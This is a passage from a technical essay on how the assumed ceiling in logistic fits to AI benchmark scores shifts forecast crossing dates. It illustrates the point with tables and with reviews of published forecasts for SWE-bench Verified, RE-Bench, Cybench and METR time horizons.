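A ceiling that is too low reverses these errors. The forecast dates for score thresholds are too late, and any threshold at or above the assumed ceiling gets no date. The dates for ability levels are too early, because the rescaled logits rise steeply as the scores approach the false ceiling. If the forecaster rescales the seven scores with a ceiling of 0.89, one percentage point too low, the fitted slope rises to 2.24 and the date for 6 logits moves from 3 years to 2.6 years.

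Forecasters who fit the ceiling as a free parameter often get one that is too low. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) reports that fitted curves level off as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noise makes this worse. He bases this on more than 15,000 fits to historical data. He repeats the warning in *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting research, and notes that some researchers don't trust any ceiling estimated before the curve's midpoint. His own remedy is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and keep the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later.

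Marketing researchers found the same bias in the Bass model, which describes how a product spreads as existing buyers influence new ones. According to *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, the estimated ceiling is often close to the last observation. Even in simulations where the model was exactly right, realistic conditions could lead to estimates 20 percent too low for the ceiling and 30 percent too high for the strength of imitation, which makes the curve steeper. Among 12 real innovations, a 10 percent rise in observed sales penetration went with a rise of roughly 5 percent in the estimated ceiling. Adding free parameters to make the model more realistic made the estimates drift more. In the running example, a ceiling estimated 20 percent too low would be 0.72, and the forecaster would conclude that systems will never reach 0.80.

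Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues observe in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level, and they recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds. In 500 simulations, they estimated the parameters of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 from five noisy measurements taken before its midpoint. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the slope was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. A curve with a ceiling of 0.88 would never reach a threshold of 0.90, although the true curve reaches it 2.2 time units after the midpoint.

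Knowing the slope clearly helped, but these averages make early data look more informative than it is. The prior for the ceiling was uniform between 0 and 2, so its mean was already 1, the correct value. Sandberg and colleagues caution that a single trial is far more uncertain than the average of 500.

Fits do not always underestimate the ceiling. The second average was slightly above the true value, and some fits to reinforcement-learning runs put the ceiling at its upper limit of 1. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) gives a rule of thumb for the size of the error, based on a simulation with about 35,000 fits. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the ceiling's error is below 20 percent with 90 percent confidence. For a ceiling of 0.90, that allows anything from 0.72 to the maximum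 pass rate of 1, so the crossing of 0.80 could come early or never.

A ceiling fitted to AI benchmark scores has already wrongly implied that models would never exceed it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to the best scores on several tests from 2020 to 2025. It put the ceiling for GPQA Diamond at 92 percent, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored 96.3 percent. For HumanEval, a programming test, the fitted ceiling was an impossible 104 percent.

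A low ceiling can also describe current systems correctly but soon go out of date. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that the top 2 percent of models of a given size exceed. For models with 13 billion parameters, that score rose from 0.03 to 0.94 on a set of hard mathematics problems between the start of their data and its end in March 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a test that relies more on knowledge, it rose from 0.15 to 0.52. Treating the early mathematics score as a ceiling for models of that size would have ruled out their ever crossing any threshold above 0.03.

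Forecasters can avoid some of these errors by reporting when the data support only a lower bound on the ceiling. Spangher and colleagues required each fitted ceiling to be at least as high as the best observed score, and on five of six AI benchmarks the fitted ceiling equaled that score. A forecaster using those five ceilings would predict that the best score will never be beaten. Spangher and colleagues accepted the values because the curves had flattened within the data. For a curve that was still rising, they would have reported only a lower bound.

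### Lopsided and unbounded intervals

Crossing dates have lopsided uncertainty even when the ceiling is fixed. Pimpale and colleagues fixed it at 1 for two of their tests and at 1.67 for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks scored relative to an expert. They then refitted their trends to 10,000 resampled versions of the data.

| Test and threshold | Central forecast | 95 percent interval | Months before and after |
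|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 0.9 | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | 5 and 18 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), 0.9 | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | 8 and 28 |
| RE-Bench, 1 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | 16 and 77 |

The right tails are long partly because the time to crossing is the remaining climb divided by the slope. With 2 logits left to climb and a slope of 2 logits per year, the crossing is a year away. A slope of 3 brings it forward by four months, but a slope of 1 delays it by twelve. The ceilings were all above the thresholds, so the method ruled out the possibility that a test's ceiling would prevent a crossing.

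An uncertain ceiling lengthens the right tail of the crossing date's distribution and can leave its interval with no upper limit. If the threshold is raised to 0.85, the beta distribution from the audit of 100 questions gives a 9 percent chance that the ceiling lies below the threshold, in which case the curve never reaches it. Even with the slope and midpoint known exactly, the 95 percent interval for the crossing date then starts at 1.1 years and has no upper limit.

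The delta method, a standard approximation, gives a misleading range for the crossing date. It multiplies the uncertainty in each parameter by the derivative of the date with respect to that parameter, then puts a symmetric margin around the estimate. *Logistic vegetation trajectories and their implications for land surface phenology* (Jin, 2026) applies it to dates in the growing season. With the audit's mean ceiling of 0.892 and standard deviation of 0.031, the method gives 1.5 years plus or minus 0.7. That interval includes implausibly early dates and excludes the possibility of no crossing.

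The forecaster can instead report the probability of a crossing by each date. In this example, that probability is about 50 percent by year 1.5 and 81 percent by year 2, and it eventually levels off at 91 percent.

These probabilities still depend on the curve having the right shape. Jin fitted ordinary logistic curves to simulated plant growth that levelled off more slowly or more quickly than a logistic curve. In one scenario with sparse, noisy data, the 95 percent intervals for the date when plants had completed 10 percent of their growth contained the true date only 34.5 percent of the time. Estimating the shape as well raised this to 84 percent, but the typical error grew from 16 days to 22.

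### Averaging over ceilings

Replacing an uncertain ceiling with its average generally gives too early a crossing date, because lowering the ceiling delays the crossing by more than raising it by the same amount brings it forward. Suppose ceilings of 0.85 and 0.95 are equally likely and the forecaster knows the slope and midpoint. The two crossing dates are then 1.39 and 0.84 years, which average 1.11 years, whereas the average ceiling of 0.90 gives 1.04 years.

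The difference becomes much larger if one possible ceiling is too low for a crossing. With equally likely ceilings of 0.80 and 1, the average ceiling is still 0.90, which still gives a crossing after 1.04 years. But the crossing happens after 0.69 years if the ceiling is 1, and never if it is 0.80.

Plotting the average of the two curves has the same flaw. Because the pass rate at any moment is proportional to the ceiling, the average curve is the curve with the average ceiling, and it crosses 0.80 at 1.04 years. A chart with this curve in the middle would show a definite crossing, even though the pass rate has only a 50 percent chance of ever reaching 0.80.

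Averaging the dates doesn't work either if the trend might never cross the threshold, because even a tiny chance of an infinite delay makes the average infinite. In the audit's distribution, the ceiling has about a 0.5 percent chance of being below 0.80, which hardly affects the median date for crossing a threshold of 0.80. The forecaster should calculate a date for each plausible ceiling, count "never" as later than every date, and report the median and other percentiles.

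### Choosing a threshold lower on the curve

Crossing dates for thresholds near the middle of the curve are much less sensitive to the ceiling. The next table applies the audit's range to five thresholds, again treating the slope and midpoint as known.

| Threshold | True date | Shift per point of ceiling error | Date with ceiling 0.94 | Date with ceiling 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.00 | 4 days | −0.04 | 0.08 |
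| 0.60 | 0.35 | 6 days | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 0.70 | 0.63 | 9 days | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 0.80 | 1.04 | 18 days | 0.87 | 1.64 |
| 0.85 | 1.42 | 37 days | 1.12 | never |

After the audit, the crossing date for 0.45, halfway up the true curve, is still uncertain by about a month and a half, compared with nine months for 0.80. If the forecaster has only early scores and assumes a ceiling of 1, the error is 17 days for 0.45 and three and a half months for 0.80.

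Crossing dates near the middle of the curve are also less sensitive to an error in the slope. A slope error moves each date in proportion to its distance from the midpoint. For example, a slope that is 10 percent too shallow delays the crossing of 0.80 by about 0.12 years but doesn't change the date for 0.45, the midpoint. An error in the midpoint's date shifts all crossing dates equally.

Noise also matters less near the middle of the climb, where the curve is steepest. The error in a date is approximately the error in the score divided by the steepness of the curve at that point. Jin calculates that the same noise produces 2.78 times as much uncertainty in the date at 10 percent of the climb as at 50 percent. By symmetry, the same holds at 90 percent. In the running example, a score of 0.80 is 89 percent of the way up, where the factor is 2.5.

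In Jin's 4,800 simulated fits, the estimated dates were more accurate in the middle of the curve than near its ends. For noisy measurements every 12 days from an ordinary logistic curve, the typical errors were 3.1 days at 10 percent of the climb, 1.6 at 50 percent and 3.3 at 90 percent. When the fit also had to estimate the curve's shape, the errors at 10 and 90 percent rose to 6.4 and 5.0 days, but the error at 50 percent hardly changed. The measurements covered the whole curve, and because the thresholds were shares of the fitted climb, the thresholds moved with the fitted ceiling. A forecast of when AI systems will reach a fixed score lacks measurements from the whole curve, and its threshold doesn't move with the ceiling, so its errors near the top should be larger.

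Time horizons depend on the steepness of the success curve in the same way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems. The curve is nearly flat over that range, so a small change in the pass rate can move a horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

Evaluators can't replace a safety threshold with a more convenient one, because a system that scores 45 percent may lack the capability they are worried about. They can look for a harder test on which that capability corresponds to a mid-range score, or use the midpoint on the current test as an alert and estimate the time left from there.

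The time remaining until a score reaches a threshold depends on the ceiling. In the running example, systems take 1.04 years to go from 0.45 to 0.80. With the slope and midpoint known, the estimate is 0.79 years with a ceiling of 1 and 1.56 years with a ceiling of 0.83. The highest plausible ceiling gives the earliest date, so an evaluator who needs safeguards ready before a score threshold is reached should plan around it. If the threshold is an ability level and the scores have reached the plateau, the lowest plausible ceiling gives the earliest date.

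## Ceilings in published capability forecasts

Anyone who extrapolates a test score has to choose a ceiling, even if only by leaving it at 100 percent. Several published forecasts are now old enough to compare with actual results. The ceiling mattered a great deal when the threshold was close to it, but the forecasts' largest errors mostly had other causes, such as sparse data or new ways of building AI systems.

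### Two sets of forecasts for the end of 2025

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and Cybench (a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions). They used the two-step method, with Chatbot Arena ratings as the measure of ability. They used a ceiling of 1 for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and 1.67 for RE-Bench, where experts' solutions score 1. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they ran 17 models with a simple agent program and added the best results from public leaderboards. For RE-Bench, they used METR's results for eight models.

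The website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them early in their careers in AI. Epoch AI later compared the median answers with the results.

| Test | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for the end of 2025 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

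Both forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were about 6 or 7 points too high, although they used different ceilings. The fitted curve could rise to 100 percent, while some survey respondents expected scores to level off at around 90 percent. Those respondents thought scores would reach that level quickly because progress was already on the steep part of the S-curve.

A forecast of 88 percent implies much more progress if the ceiling is 90 percent than if it is 100 percent. The best score early in the survey period was 71.7 percent, by OpenAI's o3. With a 90 percent ceiling, a rise from that score to 88 percent is a gain of 2.4 on the rescaled logit scale, and the actual rise to 80.9 percent was a gain of 0.8. With a 100 percent ceiling, the forecast gain is 1.1 and the actual gain is 0.5. Respondents who believed in the 90 percent ceiling should therefore have expected scores to slow well before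 reaching it.

By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had exceeded the supposed limit, scoring 93.9 percent. Pimpale and colleagues had predicted that the best score would reach 90 percent around March 2026, so their date was right to within about a month. If memorised answers contributed to the new score, that date was too early as a forecast of the underlying skill.

A more realistic ceiling would have made that date worse. An audit had put the ceiling between 90 and 95 percent. Suppose the fitted curve passed through 62 percent at the start of 2025 and reached 90 percent 14 months later. A curve with the same score and slope at the start but a ceiling of 92 percent would give a forecast for January 2026 only 3 points lower, closer to the actual score. But it would reach 90 percent almost eight months later, in the autumn of 2026.

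The software around the model made a larger difference than that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the tasks with the simple agent program and 62 percent with the best public one. When Pimpale and colleagues used only results from their simple program, the forecast date for reaching 90 percent moved from March 2026 to January 2028.

On Cybench, both forecasts were far too low, and a lower ceiling would have increased the error. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave and concluded that their forecast was probably low because some had not extrapolated the existing trend and many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The fitted curve's weakness, which its developers had pointed out, was that it relied almost entirely on models from before reasoning models, which use more computing while they work on an answer.

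The survey's most accurate forecast was for FrontierMath, where the median forecast was 40 percent and the best score was 40.7 percent. Respondents could forecast this score accurately without knowing about the test's errors, because even a ceiling of 67 percent was far above their forecast.

### A test with no fixed maximum

RE-Bench needs an assumed ceiling because its scores have no natural upper limit. Its seven problems include making a piece of code run faster and fine-tuning a small language model. The starting code scores 0 and the experts' solution scores 1, but a better solution can score more. The test's creators estimated the highest achievable score for each problem. Pimpale and colleagues averaged these estimates and got 1.67. Epoch AI averaged the maximums listed with the survey and got 1.82. It also noticed that some respondents had forecast higher scores than that.

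Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, chose a higher ceiling. Their forecast supports AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", defined as a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods starts with the date when AI systems reach 1.5 on five of the RE-Bench problems, a score that would be higher than about 95 percent of the human attempts.

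Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve with a floor of 0 to the record scores over time. They treated the ceiling as uncertain and drew it from a normal distribution centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026. They added that the ceiling did not change the forecast much, since moving it by 0.25 shifted the forecast date by around half a year.

That is true only for ceilings well above 1.5. If the slope and midpoint stay fixed, the crossing date depends on ln(1.5/(d − 1.5)), where d is the ceiling. Lowering the ceiling from 2 to 1.75 halves its distance from the 1.5 threshold. If this delays the crossing by half a year, lowering the ceiling from 2 to 1.67 delays it by about nine months, and lowering it from 2 to 1.55 delays it by about twenty months. With a ceiling of 1.5 or less, the crossing never happens. Under the forecast's distribution, the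 probability of this is about 2 percent, and the probability of a ceiling below 1.67 is about 9 percent.

A critic who writes as titotal objected to both the guessed maximum and the statement that it hardly mattered. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters agree that the statement was unclear and add the words "within this range". They defend the guess, which they based on METR's estimates and on scores that people had already achieved. In an earlier reply, they argued that an estimated maximum was better than no fit at all.

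The forecasters had the better argument on this point. Estimating the ceiling from the data gives a curve that levels off at about 0.5, close to the best AI scores at the time, even though the experts' solutions scored 1. AI scores then rose to 1.13 within the year. But titotal was right that the choice of maximum could determine the forecast, because a bad guess could not be corrected from the data.

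The new scores reduced this problem but did not remove it. According to Epoch AI, the record rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 at the end of 2025. The next table shows when a logistic curve with a floor of 0 that passes through these two scores reaches 1.5.

| Assumed ceiling | Basis | Date for a score of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | The threshold itself | Never |
| 1.55 | Slightly above the threshold | September 2027 |
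| 1.67 | Average used by Pimpale and colleagues | February 2027 |
| 1.82 | Average calculated by Epoch AI | November 2026 |
| 2.00 | Central guess of Lifland and Jurkovic | October 2026 |

The dates are rough, partly because the score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems. But the three published ceilings give dates within about four months of one another, and the choice of ceiling becomes critical only for values lower than those three.

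The ceiling hardly matters for predicting when systems will reach a score of 1, the experts' level. Pimpale and colleagues expected this around December 2026, about a year later than it happened. Raising their ceiling from 1.67 to 2 would bring the date forward by only two weeks if the curve's level and steepness in January 2026 stayed the same. Most of the error came from their curve rising too slowly, which put the January 2026 score at 0.73. Lifland and Jurkovic had suspected in April 2025 that the data behind this forecast made it too conservative.

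The fitted curve also had little influence on the final AI 2027 forecast, because Lifland and Jurkovic each replaced its date with a personal estimate. Lifland's 80 percent interval for when AI would reach a score of 1.5 ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while Jurkovic's ended in November 2026. This difference was much larger than the effect of any published ceiling. The forecasters left RE-Bench out of their next model.

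### A ceiling of 100 percent on 38 benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies a ceiling of 1 to many tests at once. It uses 1,324 scores to estimate an ability for each of 179 models and a difficulty and slope for each of 38 benchmarks. It predicts each score with the two-parameter logistic curve σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's ability and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The paper acknowledges that benchmark errors and guessing can change the ceiling and floor, but it omits these effects to keep the statistical model simple.

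Fixing the ceiling at 100 percent can make the best models look weaker than they are. If a benchmark's true ceiling is 90 percent, even a model of unlimited ability scores only 90 percent on it. Under the formula, that score corresponds to an ability just 2.2/α above the benchmark's difficulty, where α is the slope. Scores on harder benchmarks raise the ability estimate, so the fit has to balance the two, for instance by giving the faulty benchmark a shallower slope. The error is likely to be largest for models tested mainly on old benchmarks where scores have levelled off.

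The paper also tests a straight line capped at 0 and 100 percent. In cross-validation, the line does about as well as the logistic curve, with a mean squared error of 0.0095 against 0.0098, so both typically miss by about 10 percentage points. Both models have a ceiling of 100 percent, so comparing them provides no support for that ceiling. With errors this large, it would also be hard to tell a ceiling of 95 percent from one of 100 percent.

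The two shapes fit equally well but give quite different dates for scores near the top. For example, a logistic curve with a slope parameter of 2 per year reaches 95 percent 1.47 years after its midpoint. A straight line with the same midpoint and the same steepness there reaches 95 percent after 0.90 years, almost seven months earlier. The line reaches 100 percent after exactly one year, when the logistic curve is at 88 percent.

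Most scores are too far from the top to show which curve is right. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and according to the paper, this probably makes its estimates of their difficulty too high.

### A fitted ceiling for the best models

Zhang and colleagues did let the data choose the ceiling. They wanted to tell developers what score they could expect from a given amount of training compute if they also made good use of later training stages. They used about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and tested another 2,400 themselves. On six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models with a given amount of compute exceed:

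p = y₀ + L σ(a + βz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute. The floor is y₀ and the ceiling is y₀ + L, which the fit can place anywhere up to 1. The fit penalises a prediction that is too low about 49 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so that the curve follows the upper edge of the scores instead of their average.

The researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, and used the curve from each period to predict the next. On four benchmarks, including the knowledge-heavy GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On hard mathematics problems, and to a lesser extent on an instruction-following test, more new models than intended scored above the curve in the earliest comparison.

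The four successes show that the upper edge was stable, but they provide little evidence about the fitted ceilings. Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only over the range of compute that both had used, to avoid extrapolating. Each prediction also covered only the next three months. Even a horizontal line, which ignores compute, missed the intended share by only 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the logistic curve and 2.4 for a flexible curve that can take almost any rising shape.

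The additional models extended the test to releases up to March 2026. The curves from the leaderboard mostly remained above the best new scores, but the main exceptions were again in hard mathematics. There, the best scores had risen mainly among the models trained with the most compute. That end of the curve determines the ceiling, so a ceiling fitted to the older models would have been too low.

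The estimated top scores for AI models with 13 billion parameters, which rose from 0.03 to 0.94 on hard mathematics, come from a different statistical model with no free ceiling. It predicts the logit of the top score from parameter count and release date, so the score can approach 100 percent. On the logit scale, the gain was 6.2 in mathematics but only 1.8 on MMLU-Pro.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models can nearly catch up with large ones in mathematics but not on tests of knowledge. This reasonably describes current models but does not set a ceiling for future ones.

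### Hints that move small models up the curve

Forecasters sometimes have only scores near zero, which contain almost no information about the rest of the curve. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get more information from weak models by making the questions easier. They show a model part of the worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger "teacher" model influences each word the weaker model writes.

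They then fit a single formula to the scores at all levels of help:

p = max(F, c + (d − c) σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of the model's compute or size, H is the amount of help, and c and d are the floor and ceiling. F is a minimum score for models that can't yet solve the problems. Putting a larger model's size into the formula and setting H to zero gives a forecast of its score on the original test.

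The formula was tested on existing models by fitting it to the smaller members of a family and predicting the score of the largest. The median error across mathematics tests and Humanity's Last Exam was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard logistic curve. In one family, models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations were used to predict the score of a model trained with a thousand times as many. The formula's forecast was within 3 points of the actual 25.9 percent, while the standard curve's forecast was 13 points too low.

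The standard curve had a ceiling of 1, while the new formula had a free ceiling. The new formula also had an adjustable floor and used hinted scores, so this comparison cannot show how much, if at all, the free ceiling contributed to the improvement. A fair test would fit the new formula twice to the same hinted scores, once with the ceiling, d, free and once with d fixed at 1.

The individual forecasts suggest that most of the gain came from the hints. When fitted to only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the standard curve predicted close to 100 percent for the largest, which scored 12 percent. The average forecast from two kinds of hints was off by 3 points. A free ceiling could not have corrected the standard curve's forecast, because two scores near zero barely determine a slope and a midpoint, let alone a third parameter.

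Van Adrichem and colleagues also trained several copies of the smaller models and averaged their scores, which reduced the average error from 10.2 points to 3.3 for the forecasts that used a teacher model.

The free ceiling in those forecasts lets the fitted curve level off at the teacher's own score, which every model's score approaches as the teacher's influence grows. If the teacher gets some problems wrong, the scores level off below 100 percent, and fitting them with a ceiling fixed at 100 percent would distort the slope.

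But this ceiling comes from the teacher, not the original test, and the formula also applies it to large models that get no help and might do better than the teacher. When van Adrichem and colleagues fit separate curves of score against model size, they fix the ceiling at 1 because accuracy should approach that value as models grow.

Hints can also hide a test's real ceiling. Suppose a tenth of the answer keys are wrong and the worked solutions given as hints contain the same mistakes. A system that solves every problem correctly without hints scores 90 percent, but one that follows the faulty solutions can score 100 percent. To find the ceiling without hints, a forecaster still has to audit the questions or wait for scores near the top.

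### A ceiling on capability itself

The forecasts so far put the ceiling on a test score. If capability itself levels off, the ceiling belongs in the trend of ability or time horizon. A simple version makes the horizon, h, a logistic function of time:

h(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the longest horizon systems will ever reach. While the horizon h is small compared with K, it grows almost exponentially, and the logistic curve lies below the exponential by a fraction h/K. If the horizon is 12 hours and the ceiling is 100 hours, the difference is 12 percent. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so one measurement is not enough to detect such a small slowdown. The logistic curve falls a factor of two below the exponential only when the horizon reaches half of K.

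A forecaster who fits this curve and finds that the midpoint has passed is therefore predicting that the horizon will never double again. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* lists an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 26 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. If the curve had reached its midpoint by GPT-5's release, horizons could never exceed 52 minutes. Six months later, in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 70 minutes. This is strong but not conclusive evidence against such a low ceiling, because METR's margins of error are wide.

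Higher ceilings are much harder to rule out. Lifland and Jurkovic considered three trends for the 80 percent horizon, all starting from 15 minutes in March 2025 with a first doubling of about 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes the same time as the one before in the steady trend, 10 percent less in the accelerating trend and 10 percent more in the slowing trend. Lifland gave the steady and accelerating trends a probability of 45 percent each and the slowing trend 10 percent. None of the three has a ceiling. The table adds a logistic curve that levels off at 40 hours, a working week, and shows how long each trend takes to reach two horizons. It leaves out the forecasters' adjustment for AI speeding up AI research.

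| Trend in the 80 percent horizon | Time to 70 minutes | Time to 10 working years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10 percent less time | 9.4 months | 3.1 years |
| Every doubling takes the same time | 10.0 months | 6.1 years |
| Each doubling takes 10 percent more time | 10.6 months | 14.0 years |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 40 hours | 10.2 months | Never |

Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 70-minute horizon after about 11 months, slightly later than all four trends predict. But the four predictions are little more than a month apart, which is less than the uncertainty in the measurement. An evaluator who saw only this result could not tell whether horizons would reach 10 working years by 2028 or stop at a week.

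The starting point matters about as much over such short periods. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* calculates that GPT-5's horizon implies a doubling time of about seven months counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, but about four months counting from the forecast's publication five weeks later.

The forecasters rely instead on a conceptual argument. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach, so they expect growth to accelerate. The argument assumes that such systems are possible and that developers will eventually build them. A capability plateau would make the second assumption false, so the argument cannot rule one out.

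*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolates ability in a straight line, also without a ceiling. It converts ability into a 50 percent time horizon with a formula fitted to METR's earlier estimates. Its trend implies a horizon of about 8.6 hours for February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, or 7.6 hours after the adjustment for errors in task lengths, so growth had roughly followed the line.

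That check covers only about four months beyond the paper's data, but the forecast runs to October 2028, when it puts the horizon at 17 weeks. According to the paper, such a line drawn in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, would have underestimated progress over the following year.

METR's current tasks are too short to show whether time horizons will level off at much longer lengths. If horizons levelled off at 40 hours, the measurements would become unreliable before they showed the plateau. To detect it, evaluators would need many tasks that take people weeks.
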